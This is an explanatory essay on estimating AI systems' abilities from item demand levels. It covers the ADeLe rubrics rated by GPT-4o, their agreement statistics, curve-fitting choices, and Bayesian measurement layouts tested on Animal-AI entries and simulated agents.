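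The analyst estimates the weights from test results, as in an ordinary Rasch analysis, but fits only a few weights instead of a separate difficulty for every item. Fischer's data were pupils' answers to calculus problems, and his features were the rules of differentiation that each problem required. His weights therefore reflect what those pupils found hard. A language model may find different features hard. In arithmetic, for example, it may have more trouble with long numbers, which it reads in chunks of several digits, than with the carries that may trouble children.

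*An Information-Theoretic Predictive Model for the Accuracy of AI Agents* (Chmait, Dowe and colleagues, 2017) combines item response theory with difficulty computed from the task itself. It derives a minimum accuracy for an agent from the task's complexity and the breadth of its solution space. This works only for tasks whose complexity can at least be approximated, which again excludes most benchmark questions.

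The Lexile scale, which American schools use to match books to readers, is the best-known everyday formula for difficulty. Jack Stenner and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s. It calculates a text's difficulty from the logarithm of its average sentence length and the average logarithm of how often its words occur in a large collection of writing. Longer sentences and rarer words give a higher measure. A reader's measure comes from their own answers to questions about texts with known measures. A reader at 1000L should answer about 75% of questions correctly on a 1000L text, about 50% on a 1250L text and about 90% on a 750L text.

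Stenner's team fitted the two weights to the difficulties of reading-test items, which they had estimated from the answers of thousands of American schoolchildren. On other published reading tests, the formula's predictions correlated at roughly 0.9 with the observed difficulties, after statistical corrections. The scale therefore depends on a population of children rather than AI systems. Once the weights were fitted, anyone could measure a new book's difficulty without testing children on it.

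Stenner argued that this makes a reading test more like a thermometer. Some disposable thermometers are plastic strips with rows of dots, each a chemical mixture that melts at a different temperature. The manufacturer knows the melting points from the chemistry, so it doesn't need to test the dots on a sample of patients, and one patient's reading doesn't depend on anyone else's temperature. Stenner reasoned that if a theory explains what makes text hard, it can supply the difficulties, and one reader's answers are then enough to measure that reader. A norm group is needed only to show how common the result is. He also proposed testing the theory by checking whether a reader's success rate stays the same, as it should, when the text's difficulty and the reader's ability increase by the same amount.

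The argument is sound if the formula measures the causes of difficulty, but sentence length and word frequency mostly accompany difficulty rather than cause it. Shuffling the words within each sentence of a children's story makes it unreadable but leaves its Lexile measure unchanged. Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* measures 680L, which is within the American Common Core range for grades 2 and 3. A formula that works well for the texts and readers it was fitted on can still fail for others, including language models, which are very unlike schoolchildren.

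### Difficulty from a written description

In ADeLe, a rater compares an item with a rubric, a written description of six levels from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), and picks the closest level. The rating doesn't use test results, a count or a fitted formula. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, normally with three example items per level. They intended each step up to represent roughly a tenfold drop in the share of people who would succeed, but they set the levels by judgment, over several rounds of trying out the rubrics with human and AI raters.

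Eleven rubrics cover cognitive demands: attention and scanning, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, and spatial and physical reasoning. Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday life. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the test-taker is to have seen the item before, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to complete the item.

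| Rubric | An example at level 1 | At level 3 | At level 5+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scanning | Find the one blue car among red ones | Find everyone wearing glasses in a casual photo of 15 people | Follow two players through a whole basketball game |
| Modelling other minds | Copy the buttons someone presses on a vending machine | Choose a hiding place by imagining where the seeker will look | Lead a negotiation between parties with different beliefs about one another |
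| Quantitative reasoning | Count the eggs in a small basket | Work out when 100 bacteria, doubling every half hour, reach 10,000 | Build a model of stock-market trends |
| Natural sciences | Living things need food, water and air | Newton's laws of motion | String theory |
| Atypicality | The derivative of sin(x) | The sum of two very long numbers | Formula 1 circuits in the shapes of constellations |
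| Volume | 1 second to 1 minute | 10 to 100 minutes | More than 1,000 minutes |

Zhou and colleagues adapted the cognitive rubrics from an earlier set by Tolan and colleagues, which recorded only whether a task needed an ability. They left out hearing and vision, because ADeLe contains only text, and split some of the broader abilities. For example, they made comprehension and expression separate rubrics because many tasks require understanding a text but not writing one.

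Volume and atypicality account for two influences on difficulty that could be mistaken for cognitive demands. If a system gets a simple addition right 95% of the time, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. An exercise that requires all ten is harder but needs no more quantitative ability, so only its volume rating should be higher. Atypicality covers the opposite case, where a demanding question is easy for a system that has memorised the answer.

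A nineteenth measure, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess will be wrong. It is 75% for a question with four options and 100% for a good open question. It is not counted as a demand because it describes the format of the question rather than an ability the system needs.

### One item, several rubrics

The rubrics use one olympiad problem twice, at level 5+ for logical reasoning but only level 1 for spatial reasoning. The task is to find the smallest possible number of pieces when a convex polygon with 2,019 corners is divided by 2,019 straight cuts, each joining a corner to the third one along from it.

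This geometry problem has a low spatial level because the spatial rubric counts only what the simplest solution requires, and the problem can be solved by counting. Each cut crosses four others, which makes 4,038 crossings. The polygon starts as one piece, and each cut and each crossing adds another, so there are 1 + 2,019 + 4,038 = 6,058 pieces if no three cuts meet at a point. Each point where three cuts meet reduces the total by one. There can be at most 1,009 such points, so the answer is 6,058 − 1,009 = 5,049. Most of the difficulty is in proving that limit, which takes deduction.

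Several other levels follow fairly directly from the descriptions. The problem involves no other people, so modelling other minds is 0. Applied science should also be 0, since its rubric lists another geometry problem at that level. The answer is a single number, so verbal expression is about 1, and unguessability is 100%. Atypicality is probably about 2, where its rubric lists a different olympiad problem. Quantitative reasoning is less clear, because the arithmetic is elementary but finding the right things to count is not. Two careful raters could differ on it by a level or more.

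Adding digits to a sum can raise its level on one scale without raising it on another. For atypicality, "What is 2 + 2?" is at level 0, a sum of a five-digit and a four-digit number is at level 2, and a sum of two numbers with more than fifteen digits is at level 3. For identifying relevant information, even a sum with a thirteen-digit number is at level 0, because the question plainly states everything the solver needs.

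### Where the 16,108 items came from

Zhou and colleagues drew up to 500 items from each of 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, for a total of 21,996. The tasks included law-school entrance questions, chemistry problems, medical calculations and olympiad mathematics. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o flag items with wrong answers, subjective questions or ambiguous wording, and removed the 16% with the worst score on any of the three. This filter was rough. A person who checked 50 of the items flagged for wrong answers agreed with 32% of the flags, disagreed with 6% and was unsure about the rest.

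Other systems' results affected the choice of items, but not the levels assigned to them. Benchmarks qualified only if models of about GPT-4's ability scored below 75% on them. About 12% of the remaining items were then dropped because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed on whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. The 75% limit could bias the scale slightly. It excludes benchmarks on which the models did well overall, so the remaining items at a given level may be harder for such models than items of that level in general.

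GPT-4o then rated every item on every rubric. Each prompt contained one rubric, one item, and an instruction to reason step by step before giving a whole number from 0 to 5. This produced 289,944 ratings. The human raters in the study needed 30 to 60 minutes for 50 ratings, so the same work would have taken people roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours.

### How well the raters agree

Five of the authors checked a sample of 900 ratings, 50 for each rubric. Three of them rated each item independently. They then discussed every item on which their levels differed by two or more, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. They compared the resulting consensus levels with the ratings of three language models.

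They measured agreement with an index called rWG:

rWG = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance expected if raters chose levels at random)

On a six-level scale, ratings chosen uniformly at random have a variance of 35/12, or about 2.9. Three identical ratings get an agreement score of 1, ratings of 2, 3 and 3 get 0.89, and ratings of 2, 3 and 4 get 0.66. By convention, 0.7 or more is good agreement.

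| Ratings compared | Average rWG | Lowest rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, before discussion | 0.83 | 0.70 (social sciences) |
| Consensus and GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 (applied sciences) |
| Consensus and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.67 (formal sciences) |
| Consensus and Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.54 (formal sciences) |
| GPT-4o before and after reordering the answer options | 0.92 | 0.74 (everyday knowledge) |

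These figures make GPT-4o's ratings look more precise than they are. Two ratings one level apart score 0.83, so an average of 0.86 could mean that GPT-4o differed from the consensus by one level on four items out of five. The actual ratings include exact matches, near misses and a few large errors. For attention and scanning, where the index is exactly 0.86, GPT-4o matched the consensus on at most 23 of the 50 items, according to counts in the supplement to the *Nature* version.

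Easy cases also raise the average. In the sample for spatial reasoning, GPT-4o and the people both rated 29 of the 50 items level 0, and that rating is easy to give when a question has nothing to do with space. The overall figure for that rubric is 0.89, but for the other 21 items it is about 0.74.

Random errors of one difficulty level mix easier and harder items together, which makes a system's curve look flatter than it is. Errors mostly in one direction are worse, because they shift the system's estimated ability up or down.

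The figures of 0.86 and 0.83 also don't show that GPT-4o is a better rater than a person, because the lower one compares people before they had talked, while the higher one compares GPT-4o with a consensus reached after discussion had corrected errors. The raters were also among the study's authors, so their agreement doesn't show how well strangers would apply the rubrics. The reasons given for their disagreements were misread terms, cultural differences, gaps in their own knowledge on the hardest items, and some ratings that the rater could not explain afterwards.

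Some disagreements come from the boundaries between rubrics. One question is about the results of fertilisation. Human raters gave it level 0 for knowledge of applied sciences, presumably because it belongs to biology, while GPT-4o gave it level 4. An error like this adds a demand that the item doesn't have.

The last row of the table comes from a consistency test in which Zhou and colleagues shuffled the order of the options in 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate the questions again. The order should make almost no difference to what a question demands. They call the resulting agreement score of 0.92 near-perfect, but the score would be about the same if about half the ratings had moved by one level and the rest had stayed the same. For everyday knowledge, the score was 0.74 and the typical change was more than one level. Rewording the questions or changing the examples in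 the rubric would be a harder test than shuffling the options.

### Is the rater a hidden reference?

GPT-4o learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about what people find difficult, so its ratings depend to some extent on a human population even though no one tested one. This is explicit in the rubrics, where the knowledge levels follow the stages of schooling from elementary to graduate level. But the ratings don't depend on other AI systems. Adding a new model to a comparison changes none of them, so the scale still meets the narrower definition of non-populational.

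The more serious worry is that GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 systems tested. If it gave high levels to tasks it could not do, its failures would be concentrated at the top of the scale and its curve would look neater than it should. The curves of systems that resemble GPT-4o would also look somewhat too neat.

For each rubric, Zhou and colleagues correlated how far GPT-4o's rating of an item departed from the human consensus with whether GPT-4o failed that item. The average correlation was −0.06, which they read as little or no association. Correlations for single rubrics range from −0.35 for attention and −0.34 for modelling other minds to 0.38 for applied sciences. With 50 items, a correlation exceeds about 0.28 in either direction by chance only one time in twenty, so about one of the 18 rubrics would be expected to exceed it, but five do. The average is close to zero partly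 because positive and negative values cancel.

The check is therefore evidence against a general tendency for GPT-4o to overrate the difficulty of items it fails, but not against that tendency on particular rubrics. The main concern is applied sciences, where the correlation is positive. If a departure is GPT-4o's level minus the people's, as it is elsewhere in the supplement, this correlation means that GPT-4o tended to overrate the items it failed on that rubric.

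This check cannot detect errors that people and GPT-4o share. In one item, a celebrity faces rumours that the public will believe if she stays silent and that will spread further if she denies them. The solver must say what must then be true. Both the people and GPT-4o rated the item at level 5 for modelling other minds, a level meant for tasks that combine the beliefs and intentions of several agents. But the solver only has to see that the rumours do harm in both cases, which is a short logical inference about a social situation. GPT-4o answered correctly. The paper acknowledges that when a model solves an item that everyone rated very hard, all the raters may have been wrong.

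DeepSeek-V3, a second rater from a Chinese company, agreed with the consensus nearly as well as GPT-4o did, and its ratings were about as useful for predicting which items a system would solve. The levels are therefore not peculiar to one model, although both models learned from much the same kind of text and may have picked up the same habits from it. When GPT-4o was asked to rate each question's difficulty directly, from 1 to 5, its answers predicted success less well than the rubric levels did, so the rubrics seem to capture more than a general impression of difficulty. The comparison was uneven, though, because the rubric-based predictions used nineteen numbers per question (the 18 levels and unguessability), while the predictions from direct ratings used only one.

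Llama-3.1-8B's results suggest that a rater's own ability matters. This model, much smaller than GPT-4o, did worst at rating items in the formal sciences, where a rater may have to understand the mathematics to know how advanced it is. GPT-4o could have the same problem with items well beyond its ability, and the human raters admitted to gaps there too. The ratings are probably least reliable at the top of the scale, where they matter most for measuring newer and stronger systems.

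Replacing the rater is simpler than replacing a population of test-takers. The existing levels are stored with the items, so only new items will need a new rater once the May 2024 version of GPT-4o is no longer available. An evaluator can also have the new rater rate a sample of the old items, check whether its levels are higher or lower on each rubric, and correct for the difference without using any system's test results.

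## How is an ability calculated from one system's answers?

Once every item has a level for each of the 18 demands, an evaluator can measure a system using only that system's answers. The evaluator gives it all 16,108 ADeLe items, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits a separate curve for each demand. Zhou and colleagues did this for 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The result for each model is an *ability profile*, a list of 18 numbers.

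GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each answer with the correct one and scored it from 1 (surely wrong) to 5 (surely right). A score below 3 counted as a failure. The researchers checked 100 of these gradings by hand and found that 98 were right.

A system's answers depend on the settings it is run with. Zhou and colleagues capped answers at 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for ordinary models and 16,384 for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. They ran OpenAI's o1 at its "low" effort setting, so the abilities they report for o1 apply to that setting.

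### Choosing the items for each curve

Sorting all the items by their natural-science level and calculating the success rate at each level can underestimate a system's knowledge of natural science. An item at level 1 for natural science may be very hard for another reason, such as the mathematics it needs, and failures on such items would make the system look ignorant of elementary science.

Almost no items are *pure*, meaning that they demand only natural science, because even a simple question takes some reading. There are therefore too few pure items to solve this problem by using them alone. Examining every combination of levels separately is also impractical, because 18 rubrics with six levels each allow about 100 trillion combinations.

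Zhou and colleagues chose a compromise they call "dominant" slices. For a given demand and level, they keep an item if it has that level on that demand and no higher level on any other. They illustrate the rule with three items, all at level 2 for identifying relevant information.

| Item | Its highest level on any rubric | Rubrics with that level | Kept for identifying relevant information? |
|---|---|---|---|
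| A question about a population | 2 | Identifying relevant information | Yes |
| A question about a Baron Todd | 3 | Attention, everyday knowledge, atypicality | No |
| A medical question about a 58-year-old man | 5 | Applied sciences | No |

An item counts towards the curve of its highest demand, or towards several curves if demands tie for highest. The Baron Todd question counts three times, at level 3 for attention, everyday knowledge and atypicality. Ties are common. The item counts that Zhou and colleagues print on their 18 curves add up to about 50,600, so the average item appears in about three of them.

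The project's web page, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, describes a stricter rule that requires every other demand to be *lower*. That rule would exclude ties, so the counts could total no more than 16,108. The published curves must therefore come from the looser rule, and anyone who follows the web page will select different items.

### Fitting the curve

The evaluator now has a success rate for each level and fits the usual S-shaped curve to these rates:

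P(success at level x) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x − m)))

Here m is the midpoint, the level at which the system succeeds half the time, and k is the steepness (the slope, a, in the earlier IRT formula). Both can be calculated from the results because, under the formula, the natural logarithm of the odds of success equals k(m − x), which is a straight line. If a system solves 78.6% of the items at level 3 and 57.4% at level 4, the logarithms are 1.3 and 0.3. They fall by 1 per level, so k is 1, and they reach zero (even odds) at level 4.3, so m is 4.3.

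With more than two levels, the points rarely lie exactly on one such line, so the fit depends on how much weight each level gets. The natural-science curve has no items at level 1, 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. If every item counted equally, level 4 would have 63% of the weight. Zhou and colleagues instead give each level the same weight, except that they weight levels with fewer than 100 items in proportion to their number of items. This keeps chance results on the 57 level 2 items from changing the curve much.

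Zhou and colleagues don't include a floor for lucky guesses in their curves. They point to their unguessability measure, but the curves don't use it. Leaving out the floor raises some ability estimates. On questions with four options, a system that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest will score 50%. If k is 1, it reaches that score about 0.7 of a level above the point where it knows half the answers. With ten options, the shift is about 0.2 of a level. MMLU-Pro, which supplies about a third of ADeLe's items, has up to ten options per question, so the effect there should be small.

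### An assumed failure at level 20

Before fitting, Zhou and colleagues add an assumed point, a success rate of 0 at level 20, and give it as much weight as all the real levels together.

They consider the assumption plausible because each level is intended to cut the share of people who can do a task to a tenth. At that rate, about one person in ten billion billion could do a task at level 20.

If a system's success falls off clearly within the tested levels, the extra point hardly changes the curve, even with a very heavy weight. For example, a curve with a midpoint of 4.3 and a steepness of 1 already predicts about one success in 6.6 million attempts at level 20, which agrees with the assumed result.

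The assumed zero matters a great deal when success hardly changes with the level. Suppose a system solves 80% of the items at each of levels 2, 3, 4 and 5. A curve fitted to those results alone would be a flat line that never reaches 50%. With the assumed zero added at level 20, a least-squares fit crosses 50% at about level 8.2. Moving the assumed zero to level 10, with the same weight, lowers the crossing to about 6.0, even though the system's answers are the same.

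Some of ADeLe's demands have this problem to a degree. Zhou and colleagues correlated level with success across the items selected for each demand. For 14 of the 18 demands, success fell as the level rose, with correlations stronger than −0.25. The correlation was weak for everyday knowledge, social sciences and modelling other minds, and it wasn't negative for spatial reasoning.

They attribute this to a shortage of items and to benchmarks that rarely test these four demands. A shortage plausibly explains the result for modelling other minds (343 selected items) and spatial reasoning (618), but not for social sciences (2,950) or everyday knowledge (4,843). Verbal expression, which has the fewest items (290), isn't among the four. Something else must be weakening the relation for the two kinds of knowledge, possibly the other demands in the same questions. The ability estimates for all four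 demands depend more on the assumed point than the rest do, so they are less trustworthy.

### The halfway point and the area

Zhou and colleagues define ability in two ways. They usually explain it as the midpoint m, and the Leverhulme Centre's page gives only this definition. They use the area under the curve, from level 0 upwards, for the numbers in their profiles.

The two definitions give similar values because the curve is symmetrical around its midpoint. If a system solved everything up to level 4.3 and nothing above it, its curve would be a rectangle with a height of 1 and a width of 4.3, so the area would be 4.3. A real curve slopes, so it loses some area before the midpoint, where the system sometimes fails, and gains some after it, where the system sometimes succeeds. The loss and the gain would cancel out if the scale extended far enough below zero.

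Because the scale stops at zero, they don't quite cancel. The exact area is the integral of the curve from 0 to infinity. The function −(1/k) ln(1 + e^(−k(x − m))) has the curve as its derivative. It approaches 0 as x grows, and at x = 0 it equals −(1/k) ln(1 + e^(km)). The difference between those two values is the area:

area = (1/k) ln(1 + e^(km)) = m + (1/k) ln(1 + e^(−km))

The second term in the right-hand form is the gap between the two definitions. It is always positive, and it is tiny when the system almost never fails at level 0.

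| Midpoint m | Steepness k | Success at level 0 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1 | 99% | 4.31 |
| 4.3 | 0.5 | 90% | 4.52 |
| −1 | 1 | 27% | 0.31 |

A system with the flatter curve in the middle row gets a higher ability than one with the curve in the top row, though both succeed half the time at level 4.3. It does worse on easy items (84% success at level 1, against 96%) but better on very hard ones (30% at level 6, against 15%). However, ADeLe has no items rated above 5, and almost a quarter of the area under the flatter curve lies above that level. The higher ability therefore comes from extrapolating the fitted curve, with no answers to confirm it.

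The bottom row shows why the researchers prefer the area to the midpoint. They want a scale with a true zero, on which a negative ability makes no sense. A very weak system can have a midpoint below zero, whereas the area can shrink towards zero but not go below it. The weakest systems they tested were OpenAI's old models Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, which got 10% and 16% of all the items right. Neither had been trained to follow instructions, and both often repeated the question instead of answering it. Models like these would fail many items even if the items demanded nothing, and Zhou and colleagues suggest reading the curve's height at level 0 as a system's basic reliability.

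The drawback is that a weak system's ability can no longer be read as the level at which it solves half the items. The system in the bottom row has an ability of 0.31, but its curve has a success rate of only 21% at that level. For a strong system with a steep curve, the two definitions differ by a few hundredths of a level, much less than the other uncertainties in the procedure.

Zhou and colleagues also like the area because it doesn't require a particular kind of curve. An evaluator could join the observed success rates with straight lines and measure the area under them. They would still need to estimate success rates at levels without items. On the natural-science curve, the levels below 2 and above 5 have no items, and together they hold more than half the area when m is 4.3 and k is 1. Estimating is fairly safe below level 2, since a system that solves 91% of the items at level 2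 should do at least as well on easier ones, but there is no similar assurance above level 5.

### When repeating hard items leaves the ability alone

Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct solved 62% of the 3,785 items on its natural-science curve. Zhou and colleagues' thought experiment adds 500 copies of each of the 699 level-5 items to this set, which would lower the model's accuracy to below 40%. Because the copies would make up 99% of the set, the new accuracy is practically the model's success rate at level 5. Its average on the lower levels must therefore be about 67% or more.

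Zhou and colleagues are right that the model's ability would stay at 4.3, because copying an item changes neither the success rate at its level nor the weight of that level. If every item had the same weight instead, level 5 would dominate the fit, so the curve would pass almost exactly through the level-5 result. The midpoint would then move unless all the points already lay on one S-curve.

Level 2 is a small exception. It has only 57 items, so its weight is proportional to that number, but it is unclear from the description what the number is compared with. If it is compared with the size of the largest level, the copies would reduce level 2's weight. Even without the copies, that weight would have been only about 2% of a full level's, so the ability would barely change.

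New items are a harder case than copies, and they can change the ability even if every rating is perfect. The selection rule limits an item's other demands to the level in question, but level 5 is the top of the scale, so the rule excludes nothing there. A level-5 chemistry question that also requires level-5 mathematics counts at level 5 for natural science, just like one that requires only elementary arithmetic. If an evaluator adds many questions that require level-5 mathematics, the success rate at level 5 will fall, and the system's ability in natural science may fall too.

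The stability claim therefore covers changes in the number of items at each level, but not changes in the items' other demands.

ADeLe-Light, a shorter version of the item set, is a partial test with real items. To make it, Zhou and colleagues compared each item's levels with those of the ten most similar items. They marked an item as redundant if the average squared distance was below 0.21, which roughly means that eight of the ten had identical levels and two differed by one level on one rubric. They then removed a random 90% of the redundant items, leaving 6,179 of the 16,108. The 15 models' profiles were nearly the same as with the full set.

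This is good evidence that the number of near-identical items has little effect. But the remaining items all came from the original benchmarks, and the distribution of levels stayed similar. Estimating the same system's abilities from two separate collections of benchmarks would be a tougher test.

### Several high demands in one item

Each curve explains success and failure by a single demand, but most items make several demands at once. How much this matters depends on how the demands correlate across the item set.

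Suppose a system has an ability of 5 in both logic and mathematics, with a steepness of 1, and must meet each demand separately to solve an item. If the logic questions need no mathematics, its success rate falls to one half at level 5, so its measured logical ability is 5. If every logic question also needs mathematics at the same level, the system has a one-half chance of meeting each demand at level 5, so it solves a quarter of the items at that level. Its success rate is one half at about level 4.1, which becomes its measured logical ability. With five such demands always at the same level, the measured ability would be about 3.1.

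The system is the same in these cases and no other system is involved. The scores are therefore non-populational, but they still depend on which demands occur together in the questions. Zhou and colleagues concede that their selection makes the results depend on these correlations, and that this "may lead to poor calibration the less pure the items are". Some of the correlations in ADeLe are strong. For example, the ratings for learning and abstraction correlate at above 0.8 with those of two other rubrics.

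The selection rule allows the other demands to rise with the level of the demand being measured. They can be at most 2 at level 2, at most 4 at level 4, and any level at level 5. Part of the drop in success along a curve may therefore come from increases in the other demands, but the whole drop is attributed to the one being measured.

When an item ties at level 5 on six rubrics, it counts in six curves. One failure then lowers the success rate in all six, even if only one of the demands was too much for the system. One success raises all six, which may be fair because the system had to cope with everything in the question, but a failure doesn't identify what went wrong.

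### Uneven profiles

Systems that are much better at some things than at others pose a different problem. For example, a question about writing down the value of a company's machines might be level 4 for quantitative reasoning and level 3 for applied sciences, which include business. If the steepness is 1, a system with a quantitative ability of 6 and an applied-science ability of 1 has an 88% chance of managing the calculation but only a 12% chance of knowing the accounting rule, so it has about a 10% chance of answering correctly.

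The system will probably fail the question, and the failure will count at level 4 on its *quantitative* curve, because quantitative reasoning is the question's highest demand. The applied-science curve, which should show the gap in the system's knowledge, doesn't include the question. With enough such questions, the system will seem worse at quantitative reasoning than it is.

The system's weakness in applied sciences, by contrast, is measured fairly. The items that count at levels 1 and 2 for applied sciences have no other demand above those levels, so the system easily handles their other demands. The procedure therefore underestimates strengths but estimates weaknesses roughly correctly, which makes an uneven profile look flatter than it is.

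The small DeepSeek models in the study, which learned to reason from a much larger model's output, are the most likely to be affected by this. Zhou and colleagues found that their reasoning had improved but their knowledge was still limited by their size. They probably fail some reasoning items because they lack the facts, in which case their profiles understate their reasoning ability.

A check of GPT-4o's mistakes gives some support to the idea. Zhou and colleagues looked at items that GPT-4o got wrong even though both people and GPT-4o had rated their highest demand at 3 or lower. They suggest that other demands, slightly lower than the highest, may have been close to or above the model's ability. This is a possible reading of a few examples, and they didn't measure how often it happens.

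### More than one way to the answer

An item can also be easier than its levels suggest, because a system may use one ability in place of another. Psychometricians call such abilities *compensatory*. Zhou and colleagues give the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. Good hearing can make up for a blurred picture.

Language models can use similar shortcuts. Suppose a long biography full of dates is followed by a question about which club the footballer played for in 1998. A rater would reasonably give the question a high level for attention, because the reader has to find the right line. But a model that has memorized the player's career from its training data can answer without finding that line, and its success will still count as evidence of attention. The atypicality rating doesn't correct for this, because it doesn't change the question's attention level.

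As Zhou and colleagues say, their rule for choosing items assumes no particular amount of compensation between abilities, but a single curve can't show how a system got its results. Another of their analyses hints at how much abilities compensate for one another. They turned the gap between each of a system's abilities and the matching demand into a chance of success, added the chance of a lucky guess, and combined these into one prediction per item.

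In an ordinary average, a high chance on one demand can offset a low chance on another. A geometric mean multiplies the chances together and takes a root, so one very low chance makes the whole prediction low. Given one item that a system had solved and one that it had failed, a formula between these two averages gave the solved item the higher prediction 75.7% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the ordinary average and 73.8% for the geometric mean. This pattern would arise if a high chance on one demand partly offset a low chance on another, but the differences are small and only three formulas were tested.

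An evaluator could check how much the other demands distort the ability estimates without collecting new answers. They could refit the curves under the stricter rule on the Leverhulme Centre's page, which keeps an item only if every other demand is lower than the one being measured, and see which estimates change. Many curves would lose a large share of their items, and the rule would still keep the question about the company's machines, because its applied-science level is already one below its quantitative level. Fixing that case requires estimating a system's abilities together, so that a failure can count against whichever ability most likely fell short.

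## How are several abilities separated, and how much data does this take?

Before ADeLe, *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the *measurement layout*, a method that estimates a system's abilities together. ADeLe fits one demand at a time, whereas a measurement layout compares all the possible reasons for a failure.

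Their opening example is a program that has to fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls. The program must understand that the reward still exists when it is out of sight (psychologists call this *object permanence*), remember which wall it is behind, and find a way there. A failure could come from lacking any of these three abilities. But if the program does well on other tasks that need a lot of memory or difficult navigation, the most likely reason is that it lacks object permanence.

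### How a measurement layout works

A measurement layout is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. The known quantities are the demands of each item and whether the system solved it. The unknown quantities are the system's abilities, its biases (such as a tendency to turn right), and its noise level, which accounts for results that nothing else explains. Arrows lead from each ability and its matching demand to the chance of coping with that demand, and from those chances to the chance of solving the whole item.

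Each arrow needs a formula. For a single demand, this is usually a logistic function of ability minus demand, so if the demand is a distance in metres, the ability is also measured in metres.

The evaluator also has to decide how to combine the separate chances. If an item needs both abilities, the evaluator multiplies them. If either ability is enough, the evaluator adds or averages them. Other formulas fall between these. With chances of 0.9 and 0.2, multiplying gives 0.18 and averaging gives 0.55.

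The last ingredient is a *prior*, which is how plausible each value of each unknown is before any results come in. Burden and colleagues mostly used flat priors, which treat every ability within a fixed range as equally plausible. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior plausibility of each possible profile by the probability that a system with this profile would have produced the observed results. When abilities vary continuously, there are too many profiles to list, so software draws a few thousand at random, in proportion to this product. The average of the draws is the estimated profile, and their spread is its uncertainty. The same network can then predict the chance of success on a new item from the estimated profile and the item's demands.

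### An example with two abilities

Suppose a system's memory and navigation can each be either 1 (weak) or 4 (strong), and all four combinations are equally plausible at first. Every item needs both abilities, so the chance of success is

P(success) = σ(memory − memory demand) × σ(navigation − navigation demand)

where σ is the logistic curve with a slope of 1. The system takes three items, with demands for memory and navigation of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3). It fails the first, passes the second and fails the third.

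| Profile (memory, navigation) | Success on (3, 0) | Success on (0, 3) | Success on (3, 3) | Chance of fail, pass, fail | Plausibility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak memory (1, 4) | 12% | 53% | 9% | 43% | 66% |
| Weak navigation (4, 1) | 53% | 12% | 9% | 5% | 8% |
| Both strong (4, 4) | 72% | 72% | 53% | 9% | 14% |
| Both weak (1, 1) | 9% | 9% | 1% | 8% | 12% |

The odds of weak memory against weak navigation start at 1 to 1 and end at 8.7 to 1. The failure on the first item multiplies them by 1.9. The pass on the second multiplies them by 4.6, because a system with weak navigation would rarely pass it. The failure on the third leaves them unchanged, because both profiles had the same 9% chance of passing it.

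That third failure still lowers the probability that the system's memory is strong from 32% to 22%, but it lowers the probability that its navigation is strong only from 83% to 80%. ADeLe's procedure would count this failure equally on both curves because the two demands are equal. The layout attributes the failure mostly to memory because the results on the other two items already gave reason to doubt that memory is strong.

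To separate two abilities, a test needs items whose demands on them vary separately. If every item in the example had demands of (3, 3), a thousand answers would not distinguish weak memory from weak navigation.

### Sixty-eight programs in an arena

Burden and colleagues first tried the method on 68 entries to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programs look for a reward in a simulated three-dimensional arena. They chose 69 simple tasks and described each by the reward's size, its distance, whether it was to the left or right, and whether it started behind the program. The four unknowns for each entry were navigation ability, visual ability, a left-right bias and a noise level.

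The formula for navigation was

σ(navigation ability − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + bias × side)

where "behind" is 1 for a reward behind the program and 0 for one in front, and "side" is −1 for left and 1 for right. A reward 4 units away therefore counts as 6 if the program has to turn round. The layout multiplied this by a similar term for seeing the reward and then mixed in the noise.

To test the predictions, they held out a fifth of the tasks and scored the forecasts with the Brier score, repeating this 15 times. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, so 0 is perfect and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. For entries that succeeded on 20% to 70% of tasks, the layout's forecasts scored better than forecasts based only on the entry's overall success rate.

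The profiles were imprecise. Two entries, Juohmaru and daydayup, solved 54% and 52% of the tasks. Their estimated navigation abilities were 2.5 and 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.3, but with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.3, so the difference may not be real. A flat prior on this scale has a standard deviation of 1.5, so 69 results had narrowed the range only modestly.

A weak ability can also make another hard to estimate. The entry cocel solved 36% of the tasks and had an estimated navigation ability of only 0.25. Its visual ability was estimated at 1.07, above the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.51. That estimate mostly reflects the flat prior, which alone gives 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.55, because the results of a program that can hardly reach anything reveal little about how well it sees.

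### Thirty agents with known weaknesses

Nobody knew the true abilities of the competition entries, so Burden and colleagues ran a second test with 30 invented agents. One group simulated the agents' results on 2,188 object-permanence items. A second group built the layout, with seven abilities, a bias and a noise level, and tried to describe the agents without knowing how the first group had designed them.

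The layout's ability estimates described about 75% of the agents correctly and did best on agents with a single weakness. For example, one agent solved 95% of the items without lava but 10% of the items with it. The layout gave this agent a lava ability of 0.08 out of 1 and high scores for everything else. Its forecasts for the agent had a Brier score of 0.067 (lower is better), compared with 0.250 for forecasts based on the overall success rate.

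It failed on two "fraudsters", which had no object permanence and went to where they had last seen the reward. The second group concluded that both had object permanence. The fraudsters' trick works on nearly every item in the set, but fails on some in which the lights go out while the reward rolls away. Only 36 of the 2,188 items tested object permanence in that way.

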